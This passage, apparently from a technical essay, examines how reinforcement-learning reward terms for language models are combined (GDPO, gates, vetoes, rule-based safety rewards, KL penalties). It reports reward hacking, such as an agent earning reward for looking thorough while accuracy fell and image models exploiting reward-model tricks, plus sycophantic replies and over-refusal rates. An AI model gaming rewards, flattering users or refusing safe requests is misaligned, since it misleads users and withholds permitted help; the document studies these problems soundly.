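Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, language models learned to call external tools such as search functions. They received a reward of 0 or 1 for format and another from −3 to 3 for how well the tool names and inputs matched the correct ones. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four replies per question, and averaged the results of five runs. On a standard test of tool use, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting.

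Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, which they attributed to unstable training. The ranges of the rewards may also have contributed. Replies could differ by 6 points on correctness but only 1 on format, so without the division, groups whose replies differed only in format would have produced comparatively weak updates.

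The mathematics experiment is more revealing because its two goals compete. The team trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 replies per problem. Each reply earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. "Too long" is the share of replies over the limit.

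| Model | Before training: correct / too long | GRPO: correct / too long | GDPO: correct / too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but all three were less accurate on AIME after training than before, with either method. On easier tests, accuracy often rose, and GRPO sometimes scored slightly higher than GDPO, as it did with the 7-billion-parameter model on olympiad problems (60.2% to 59.7%).

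For the third task, the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote code. Its rewards were the share of tests passed and a length reward that it could earn only if the code passed every test. On all four benchmarks, the model passed more tests when trained with GDPO than with GRPO, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. The team then added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Under GDPO, this cut the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks, from 48.4% to 45.1% in the worst case, although the team had not reduced the weight on passing tests.

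The batch step may explain some of that fall. If five normalised rewards are uncorrelated and have equal weights, their sum has a standard deviation about √5 times as large as a single reward's. Rescaling the sum leaves correctness with about 45% of the influence it would have alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' notes on reinforcement learning, attributes a failed run with five rewards to this kind of dilution. The practitioners tried four GDPO variants, and none beat their baseline, which gave the other rewards only when the answer was correct. The notes summarise run logs and aren't a controlled comparison. One variant crashed or was unstable, and another ran out of memory.

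Other groups have found smaller gains than NVIDIA's best results. Chen and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions about images, report that GDPO was 2% more accurate than GRPO on average. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on three tasks. GDPO led by 2.0 points on database queries with a smaller model and by 0.6 with a larger one. It led by 0.3 points or less on following instructions, well within the variation between runs. It did learn faster in their tool-calling experiment, typically reaching a format reward of 0.8 in 19 steps, compared with 34 for GRPO.

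Zhai and colleagues criticize GDPO for spreading each reward evenly over a whole reply. If a tool call has perfect inputs but lacks a required tag, the penalty for the missing tag falls equally on the inputs. They instead direct each reward towards the words its check depends on, which raised average accuracy on database queries by 1.3 and 1.6 points over GDPO.

The closest test to the business-plan example comes from image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined a Bradley–Terry reward model of people's image preferences with a checklist of yes/no questions about whether the image followed the prompt. A language model wrote the questions for each prompt. Training one image model on a preference reward alone raised that reward by 33% but lowered the checklist score by about 14%.

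Ban and colleagues argue that a plain weighted sum is extremely hard to tune when a preference score and a 0-to-1 checklist vary by very different amounts. They used GDPO with both weights at 1. On a second image model, the checklist score rose by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score. But an AI judge preferred the GDPO model's images to those from a model trained on a plain weighted sum only 51.3% of the time. Most of the improvement seems to have come from using both rewards, and very little from normalising them before adding.

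Several 2026 methods keep GDPO's separate normalisation but adjust the weights automatically during training. Zheng and colleagues' correction increases the weight on rewards that rarely distinguish between replies. *DVAO* (2026) argues that combining separately normalised rewards treats the goals in isolation, and gives more weight to rewards with higher variance within a group. These rules can favour different goals, and neither depends on which goal people care about more. They may well make training more efficient, but a reviewer would no longer have a fixed weight to approve.

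### When changing a weight barely changes the model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights changed the result. In their mathematics experiment, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. Shortening an answer is much easier than solving the problem. To try to counter this, the team kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

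Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.75 changed the share of over-length AIME answers by 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Cutting it to 0.5 instead changed the share by 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. These changes were not always in the expected direction, and the share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

Their explanation is that a model tends to maximise the easier reward whatever its weight. Listing the possible totals suggests a further reason, with v as the weight on length:

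| Answer | Total with the ordinary length reward | Total if only correct answers earn the length reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and short enough | 1 + v | 1 + v |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short enough | v | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward, correctness and length conflict only when a correct answer is too long and a wrong one is short enough. The correct answer then has the higher total at any weight v between 0 and 1. In every other pair where only one answer is short enough, that answer does at least as well on correctness, so it wins at any positive weight. GRPO therefore ranks the four kinds of answer in the same order at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and changing the weight alters only the distances between them. On problems where every answer is wrong, GRPO's division cancels v, so a short wrong answer gets as much encouragement at 0.25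 as at 1.0.

The right-hand column shows the fix that the team tested, a simple gate, which makes one reward depend on another. A short wrong answer now earns nothing. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, but the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO improved less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and left 29.2% of answers too long. The gate also let the team use the weight for fine adjustment, as intended, which they couldn't do before. As they lowered the weight from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of over-length answers rose steadily under both methods.

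Giving a score more weight can also lower it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Each diagram was scored from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it followed the rules of the notation), readability, and faithfulness to a reference diagram. The training algorithm was related to GRPO and, like GRPO, normalises the total. One run weighted the three scores equally, and three others gave 60% of the weight to one score and 20% to each of the others. The table compares the emphasised score with the same score under equal weights, on 105 new descriptions.

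| Score given 60% of the weight | Llama 3.1 8B: equal weights → 60% | Qwen 2.5 14B: equal weights → 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

The score given extra weight rose in only one of the six cases, and in that case syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.812. The Llama model with extra weight on syntax came to produce similar, rule-breaking diagrams regardless of the description.

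The weights can't explain this as a trade-off, because the model trained with equal weights scores higher even under the 60/20/20 weights. With those weights applied to both Llama models' average scores, it gets 0.86, while the model trained on the 60/20/20 weights gets 0.68. Training on the 60/20/20 objective therefore failed to produce the better model, even though that model scores higher on the same objective. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the four diagrams in each group differed too little in syntax to give a useful signal once syntax dominated the total.

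The advice to use equal weights by default is stronger than the evidence supports. Two mathematically identical equal-weight runs scored 0.869 and 0.926 on syntax for Llama, so chance or small differences in the code can move the result by nearly 0.06. The drop to 0.662 is much larger than that, but Llama also fell to 0.664 with equal weights when the team skipped the earlier training on worked examples. From that starting point, extra weight on syntax gave a higher score, 0.769, though only 26 of the 105 diagrams were valid, compared with 88 under equal weights. The drop may have more to do with how this model trains than with the weights.

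These experiments show that choosing w only partly decides which goal takes priority. Once the developer has fixed the scale, w determines which of two replies earns the higher total. But it can't reinforce a good reply that the policy never writes, and it does little to stop the policy from pursuing an easy goal that most comparisons reward at any positive weight. In the business plan example, B beats A at a w of 2 whenever the policy writes both and the scores keep their original units. If flattery is easy for the policy to produce and it almost never writes an accurate criticism, raising w to 3 may change very little.

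## Choosing the rule that combines the rewards

When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing its weight began to have the effect they wanted. This changed the rule that combines the rewards, and a weight has no meaning until a developer has chosen that rule. Most developers use a weighted sum, which is easy to analyse but assumes that enough of one reward can always make up for a shortfall in another. Other rules replace that assumption with different ones.

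### How each rule scores the two replies

In the table below, r is the learned reward, h is the accuracy check, and τ (tau) is the accuracy score a reply needs to pass. The flattering reply A still has r = 2.0 and h = 0, and the accurate reply B has r = 0.5 and h = 1.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Winner | Judgment built in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | r + wh | 2.0 | 0.5 + w | B if w is above 1.5, otherwise A | A fixed amount of learned reward makes up for a failed check |
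| Weights fitted to rankings | r + wh, with w = 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | B, if the written policy ranks B first | The policy's rankings are right |
| Gate | h + r if h ≥ τ, otherwise h | 0 | 1.5 | B | Popularity counts only for replies that pass |
| Veto | r, but a positive r becomes 0 if h < τ | 0 | 0.5 | B | Failing forfeits credit, and passing earns none |
| Product | r × h | 0 | 0.5 | B | Halving one score cancels out doubling the other |
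| Strict priority | Compare h, and use r only to break ties | – | – | B | No amount of popularity makes up for any loss of accuracy |

In the second row, 2.5 is the smallest weight that puts B a full point ahead.

The gate and the veto favour B because the developer has let accuracy control the learned reward. If the developer instead gave the accuracy reward only to replies with a learned reward of at least 1, the flattering reply, A, would win by 2.0 to 0.5. Choosing which reward controls the other is a value judgment, even when the developer sets no weights.

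The gate, the product and the veto also depend on where the learned reward has its zero, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every learned score doesn't change the reward model's predictions about people's choices, but it gives A −1.0 and B −2.5. Under the gate, A now scores 0 and B scores −1.5. Under the product, A scores 0 and B scores −2.5. The veto cancels only positive learned rewards, so A keeps its −1.0 and beats B's −2.5. The flattering reply wins under all three rules, while the weighted sum still has its threshold at 1.5 and strict priority still ranks B first. A developer who wants a gate, a veto or a product should first put the learned reward on a scale with a meaningful zero.

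Strict priority, which researchers also call lexicographic ordering, works best with a pass-or-fail check. If the check gives fine-grained scores, a reply with 0.91 for accuracy beats one with 0.90, however much worse it is in every other way. Some rewards called lexicographic don't give strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to improve scientific ideas, scores each idea on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets out of all nine. The stated aim was to give the model more to learn from early in training, but an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items gets 7.

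### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the model can also write reply C, which mentions the flaw in the business plan tactfully but understates it. C has a learned reward of 1.1, and a version of the accuracy check that allows partial credit gives it 0.5. A reasonable person might well choose C because it is more accurate than A and has a higher learned reward than B, but no weighted sum of the two rewards will rank it first.

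| Weight on accuracy | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w = 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| w = 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| w = 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

C beats A only if w is above 1.8, and it beats B only if w is below 1.2, so no value of w selects C. On a graph of learned reward against accuracy, the straight line from A to B has a learned reward of 1.25 at an accuracy of 0.5. C, at 1.1, lies below that line, and a weighted sum can only select options on or above it. If C's learned reward were 1.4, C would win for any w between 1.2 and 1.8.

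Other rules can select C. Multiplying the rewards gives C 0.55 and B 0.5. A gate with a cutoff of 0.5 gives C 1.6 and B 1.5. Requiring accuracy of at least 0.5 would also select C, and an algorithm can enforce such a constraint by adjusting a multiplier during training.

A language model chooses its replies at random, so a policy can write A half the time and B half the time. Its average learned reward is then 1.25 and its average accuracy is 0.5, which equals C's accuracy with a higher learned reward. If only averages matter, nothing is lost if the weighted sum never selects C.

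Relying on this has two problems. First, a weighted sum gives no reason to choose an even mixture. At w = 1.5 every mixture of A and B has the same total, while at any lower weight the best policy always writes A and at any higher weight it always writes B. (A KL penalty softens this jump.) Second, each user gets one reply rather than an average. Under the even mixture, half of the users get a misleading answer about their business plan, while under C everybody gets a warning, if a weak one. Averaging seems fine for something like length, but it is much harder to accept for whether somebody was misled.

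The product rule treats the mixture differently because training multiplies the scores for each reply before averaging. A's reward is 0 and B's is 0.5, so the mixture averages 0.25, less than half of C's reward. A developer who instead multiplies the average scores gets 1.25 × 0.5, or 0.625, and would wrongly conclude that the mixture is better than C.

### Fitting weights to a written policy

The clearest published case of combining a learned helpfulness reward with written safety rules is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to avoid some problems with collecting human labels for safety. For example, when annotators ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Fixing a mistake like this can mean collecting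 the labels again.

Their method starts from two written policies. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, here covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings, or full compliance. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on both policies, and they do not study that process.

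The method then turns the policies into a reward as follows:

1. Researchers break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user.
2. Rules sort combinations of propositions into classes, from ideal to disallowed. For a request that the model should refuse, an apology with a plain refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and a reply containing the forbidden material is worst.
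3. A fixed language model, the grader, reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. These probabilities, together with the probabilities of the classes, are the features that go into the reward. There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on the type of response.
4. The total reward adds the features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

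In symbols, for a prompt x and a reply y:

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The helpfulness score has a fixed weight of 1.

The researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 synthetic replies (268 to requests the model should answer, 132 to requests that call for a brief refusal and 118 to requests that call for a gentle one). They used these labels to improve the grader's instructions by hand, not to set the weights. The largest grader's answers matched the labels 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

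To fit the weights, the team generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the disallowed content. The rules put the replies in order, and an optimiser looked for weights that put the total rewards in the same order. It minimised a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of replies:

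loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, so a larger lead has no benefit. If the written policy ranks B above A, the loss for the business plan is 1 + 2.0 − (0.5 + w) = 2.5 − w, which reaches zero at w = 2.5.

One ranking can also require a higher weight and another a lower one. Suppose the policy ranks a misleading reply higher in a second case, where that reply leads by 3 points of learned reward. The loss there is zero only if w is at most 2. No weight makes both losses zero, but any w from 2 to 2.5 minimizes the total loss and still ranks both pairs correctly.

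This method handles arbitrary units as long as the developer refits the weights for each new reward model. If the learned scores double, the fitted weight for the first pair rises from 2.5 to 4, and B still wins by a point. Refitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The team also penalised large weights as far as they could without increasing ranking errors. This fits OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, which describes setting the strength of the rewards to enforce safety without affecting the final reward more than necessary. OpenAI reports using these rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

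Mu and colleagues compared three models. One learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from human safety labels, and the third used the rule-based rewards. Without knowing which model had written each reply, researchers on the team judged replies to 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Model | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
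| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, safety and not over-refusing, so it treats them symmetrically. A reader who cares more about one can instead decide how many points of not over-refusing a point of safety is worth. Replacing human labels with rule-based rewards lowers the safety score by 2.7 points and raises the score for not over-refusing by 12.3. The rule-based model is therefore better than the human-label model unless a point of safety is worth more than about 4.5 points of not over-refusing. It is also better than the helpfulness-only model unless a point of safety is worth less than about 0.3 points.

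That range is wide, but it depends on the test. On public prompts, the rule-based model avoided disallowed content in 96.0% of its replies to unsafe requests, compared with 99.8% for the model with human labels. It complied with 99.5% of safe requests that sounded alarming, compared with 95.5% for the human-label model. On these tests, the upper limit of the range falls from 4.5 to about 1.1, so anyone who values safety even slightly more than compliance with safe requests should prefer the human labels.

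In an appendix, the researchers tested hand-set weights of 1 for the ideal class, 1/3 for replies with minor style flaws, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical replies, and −1 for disallowed content. They then tried the same weights multiplied by ten. These runs used a smaller model. The appendix's column headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped, because its text describes the opposite pattern. The figures below follow the text.

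| Weights | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Setting the weights by hand produced safer models than fitting them did, but those models refused more safe requests. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten changed each of those two measures by less than 3 points but changed style enormously. The fitted weights aren't better on every measure, so the main argument for them is that they come from rankings in the written policy. Someone who objects to a fitted weight can find the ranking behind it and dispute that.

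### The prompt mix as a hidden weight

Mu and colleagues also varied the ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, while keeping the reward formula fixed. They found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. In their main runs, the two kinds of prompt were equally common.

The training objective is an average over prompts, so the share of each kind of prompt multiplies its rewards. If q is the share of unsafe prompts, then

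J = q × (average reward on unsafe prompts) + (1 − q) × (average reward on safe prompts)

Raising q, the share of unsafe prompts, from a half to two thirds gives unsafe prompts twice the influence of safe ones. Without normalisation, this has the same effect as doubling every reward on an unsafe prompt. The weighting matters because one network answers every prompt, so a habit of refusing that it learns on dangerous requests can spread to harmless ones. If the policy could learn a separate reply for each prompt, the weighting would make no difference. GRPO rescales the rewards within each prompt, which cancels the effect of doubling the rewards on unsafe prompts but not the effect of doubling the number of unsafe prompts.

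Changing the mix of prompts can improve one result without making others worse. The team had poor results with the style of gentle refusals when they had about one prompt calling for them for every four safe requests. They added more of these prompts to bring the ratio to roughly one to one. The style improved, and their other safety measures didn't get worse.

The balance of examples in the reward model's training data matters too. The team's first model with human safety labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the comparison data came with a refusal ranked low, so examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad ones by three to one. Safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand to get a usable baseline, the second model in the comparison above.

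Developers seldom present the mix of training prompts as a value choice. *CONCUR* (2026), a study of training with many rewards on several tasks, gives every reward a weight of 1 and uses equal shares of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and writing prompts. Equal shares may be sensible, but they are still a choice, so anyone approving the coefficients should also see the prompt counts.

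### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different rule for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply with a severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns no reward even if it is helpful, and a useless reply earns almost none even if it is safe. Helpfulness includes offering a good alternative or clearly explaining a refusal, so a model can still earn reward when it can't safely answer a question. The older approach trained models to decide whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which Yuan and colleagues show was brittle. For example, OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound at a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused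 when the same request sounded slightly more suspicious.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while adhering strictly to safety constraints. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores enforces those constraints strictly only when the safety score is zero, because a borderline violation gets an intermediate score. A reply with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, more than a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.5. Squaring the safety score would reduce the risky reply's reward to 0.36, below the safe reply's 0.5. The exponent on the safety score therefore acts as an implicit weight, which the developer has set to 1 here.

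In their experiments, the new training improved safety on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, kept it about the same on openly malicious ones, and made the safe replies more helpful. One comparison held the model and the amount of safety training constant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards, because the new method also changed the worked examples and asked the model to choose between answering, giving general guidance and refusing. A weighted sum with the same examples might have done as well.

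### Gates and vetoes in three 2026 projects

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the same notes that recorded failed attempts with GDPO, describes what can go wrong with a plain sum. The model was a four-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching a text collection. Its reward combined five hand-written terms: a correctness score and a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

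Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was earning reward for looking like a careful researcher, which was easier than answering correctly. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and again after Verma doubled the maximum length to rule out cut-off answers as the cause.

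The fix was a gate that opens gradually. With c as the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and σ as the logistic function, the new reward was

reward = c + c × σ(c) × (all the other terms)

A wrong answer now gets nothing from the other terms, a half-right one gets 31% of their value, and a fully correct one gets 73%. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the loophole. That is true for questions the agent can't answer, because every reply gets the same correctness score and only the other terms distinguish them, whatever the weights. But when some replies are correct and others are wrong, a larger weight on correctness would also have helped.

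As a side effect, this gate also switches off the penalties, so an agent that makes a dozen pointless searches and then answers wrongly is not penalized for the searches. The evidence for the gate is thin. A run without it still worked, but less well, and two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, disagree about its average accuracy (30.8% and 23.1%).

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, build on the earlier image work that paired a preference reward with a checklist. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about five million human votes and again normalised each reward separately and set every weight to 1. They added two things:

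- A reward for leaving out anything the user didn't ask for, which applies only when a classifier labels the prompt as strict. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style probably won't mind a few flowers.
- A veto for known tricks that please the reward model, such as drifting towards photorealism when the user asked for a storybook illustration. If a detector finds one, any positive preference reward becomes zero. An image without the trick earns no bonus, so the model can't collect points just by satisfying the detector.

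An AI judge compared each trained model's images with the untrained model's. With only the preference reward and the checklist, the win rate was 58.9%. The first addition raised it to 64.2%, while applying the same reward to every prompt, strict or not, gave 60.5%. Using the detectors as a veto gave 63.5%, while adding their verdicts as another reward with a weight of 1 gave 52.6%. The veto was the better way to use the detectors, but it didn't improve on the 64.2% win rate reached without them. Each result comes from a single training run.

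The veto only cancels credit, so it might not reverse a ranking. If the average learned reward in the batch were 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1, A's normalised score would be +1.0 and B's −0.5. A veto would cut A's score to 0, which is still higher than B's, so B, the accurate reply, would need credit from another reward to win. In the image study, the checklist provides such credit.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a harsher veto in a third project, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, which trained a model to act as a caregiver in conversations with simulated dementia patients. They object to treating safety as one normalised score among several because the others can outweigh it. In their example, a conversation that scores 8 on its care goal but includes a safety violation could rank above a safe one that scores 5.

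A normalised pass-or-fail score counts for less when failures are common. If one conversation in a group of ten contains a violation, it scores 3.3 points below the safe ones. If five do, each scores only 2 points below the safe ones, a gap that four other rewards can easily make up.

Song and colleagues instead give every conversation with a violation a fixed score of −16. The remaining rewards add up to between −5 and 5, so a safe conversation always ranks higher. Subtracting a penalty of 16 after normalising the other rewards would also guarantee this, because 16 exceeds the 10-point range of those rewards.

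Adding only the veto to GDPO cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8% of conversations, while care quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team also gave the model feedback on each turn and replaced normalised scores with ranks, the veto cut violations from 6.8% to 2.1%, and quality was 0.82 with or without it. The earlier drop in quality therefore wasn't inherent in the veto. An AI judge scored all these conversations. Even the best model had a violation in about one conversation in fifty, so a veto in training makes violations less likely but doesn't prevent them all once people are using the model.

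### What gates cost

A pass-or-fail gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If it writes 16 replies about the business plan and none passes the accuracy check, they all get the same score. Verma warns about this case and suggests starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks. This seriously limits the gate's use to the developer whose model almost never writes an accurate criticism, because the gate helps no more than a larger w.

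Gates also discard useful distinctions among failures. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises both common approaches, adding the rewards and gating them. Adding them can let a secondary reward overturn the primary one, while a gate ignores the secondary reward for every reply that falls below the cutoff, even when that reward is informative. The paper proposes a softer rule that keeps those distinctions without letting them reverse the primary ranking.

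An error in the check also does more harm under a gate or a veto, where it can remove a reply's whole learned reward, than in a weighted sum, where it removes w points. Ban and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let their detectors act on every prompt, including those where the user wanted the supposed trick. The win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with their own reward model, though it barely changed with a public one.

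The cutoff is also a value choice. *CONCUR* caps the secondary rewards at the level of the primary score whenever that score is below 0.5. A reply with a secondary score of 0.9 gets 0.49 for it if its primary score is 0.49, and the full 0.9 if its primary score is 0.50, so a gain of 0.01 on the main task raises the secondary reward by 0.41. With the three business-plan replies, moving the gate's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the winner from the tactful understatement to the blunt criticism. A developer who replaces w with a gate still has to decide how accurate a reply must be, and reviewers can test that decision the same way they would test a weight, by looking at replies just above and just below the cutoff.

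## Setting the penalty for leaving the reference model

The thresholds so far leave out the last term of the training objective, the KL penalty β KL(π ‖ π₀). Developers usually present β as a setting that keeps training stable, but it is also the weight on the goal of replying as the reference model would.

Splitting the logarithm inside the KL term makes this explicit. If R(x, y) is the weighted total of all the other rewards, the objective equals

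E[ R(x, y) + β log π₀(y | x) ] + β H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many replies. The penalty therefore adds a bonus for variety and one more hand-specified reward, β log π₀(y | x). That reward is higher for replies that the reference model was more likely to write, so it favors whatever habits the reference model already had.

### The best policy for a given β

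Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the policy that maximises this objective. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible replies. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Add the term λ(1 − Σ π(y)), which forces the probabilities to sum to 1.
2. Differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero: R(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) − λ = 0.
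3. Solve for π(y). Everything that doesn't depend on y goes into a constant, Z.

The result is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z

The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. Fan interprets the formula as generalised Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Practical algorithms only approximate the objective, so a trained model may not reach the optimal policy.

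Z cancels when comparing two replies:

π*(B) / π*(A) = [π₀(B) / π₀(A)] × exp((R(B) − R(A)) / β)

For the business plan, suppose the reference model writes the flattering reply A with probability 0.6 and the accurate reply B with probability 0.4. At w = 2, B's total is 0.5 higher than A's.

| β | Factor by which B's lead multiplies its odds | Probability of B | KL from the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
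| 0.1 | 148 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.001 |

At β = 5, the model still writes A more often than B, although B has the higher total. B becomes more common only if w is above 1.5 + 0.41β, where 0.41 is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. The threshold is 1.54 for β = 0.1, 1.70 for β = 0.5 and 3.53 for β = 5.

The penalty can also favour accuracy. If the reference model had written B 60% of the time, B would stay the more common reply at β = 5, even with no accuracy check.

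If the reference model almost never writes an accurate criticism, a small β may not be enough. With a reference probability of 0.001 for B and β = 0.1, the best policy writes B only 13% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that a reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

### How β interacts with the other weights

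Rewards enter the formula only as R/β, so multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. If a developer doubles both weights in the business-plan example, B leads by 1.0 instead of 0.5, and its probability at β = 0.5 rises from 0.64 to 0.83. The relative weights of accuracy and learned reward stay the same, but the reference model's probabilities count half as much against either.

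A developer can therefore alter the reference model's influence without changing β. Retraining the reward model can do this if the new scores are more spread out. Adding another reward can also do it, because an extra term often widens the gaps between total rewards.

Normalising the rewards complicates the choice of β. Lambert explains that developers traditionally subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, while the usual version of GRPO adds it to the training loss. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation before adding the penalty, so multiplying them all by ten makes no difference. For a group containing only A and B at w = 2, the division turns B's lead of 0.5 into 1.41, so the group trains as if β were about a third of its stated value. In a group whose totals have a standard deviation above 1, the division shrinks the leads and the penalty counts for more.

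An experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) fits this account. It compared how many successful groups of attempts small models needed in training under different settings. Models trained with both a β = 1 penalty and division by the standard deviation needed about as many as models trained with neither. One would expect this if the division strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty.

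### Ways to set it

The simplest procedure is to fix β for the whole run. Published values vary widely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives 0.04 as a common choice when a program can check the answers, and calls a β of 1 a stress test. Other recent projects use 0.001 or 0.0001. These values are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

A developer can instead choose how far the policy may move and let a controller adjust β. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trained Llama 3.2 models on scientific argumentation, set a KL target of 0.03. Its controller multiplied β by 1.5 when the measured KL was more than 20% above the target and divided it by 1.5 when KL was more than 20% below, keeping β between 0.02 and 0.15.

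A controller removes much of the dependence on reward units. If it held KL at 0.12 in the business-plan example, it would settle at β = 0.5 and B would have a probability of 0.64. If every reward then doubled, it would raise β to 1.0, and B's probability would stay at 0.64. This works only while β stays inside its bounds. The developer still has to justify the target, and a target of 0.001 would leave A as the more common reply at w = 2. (Some methods go further and make closeness to the reference model the main objective, with the rewards as constraints.)

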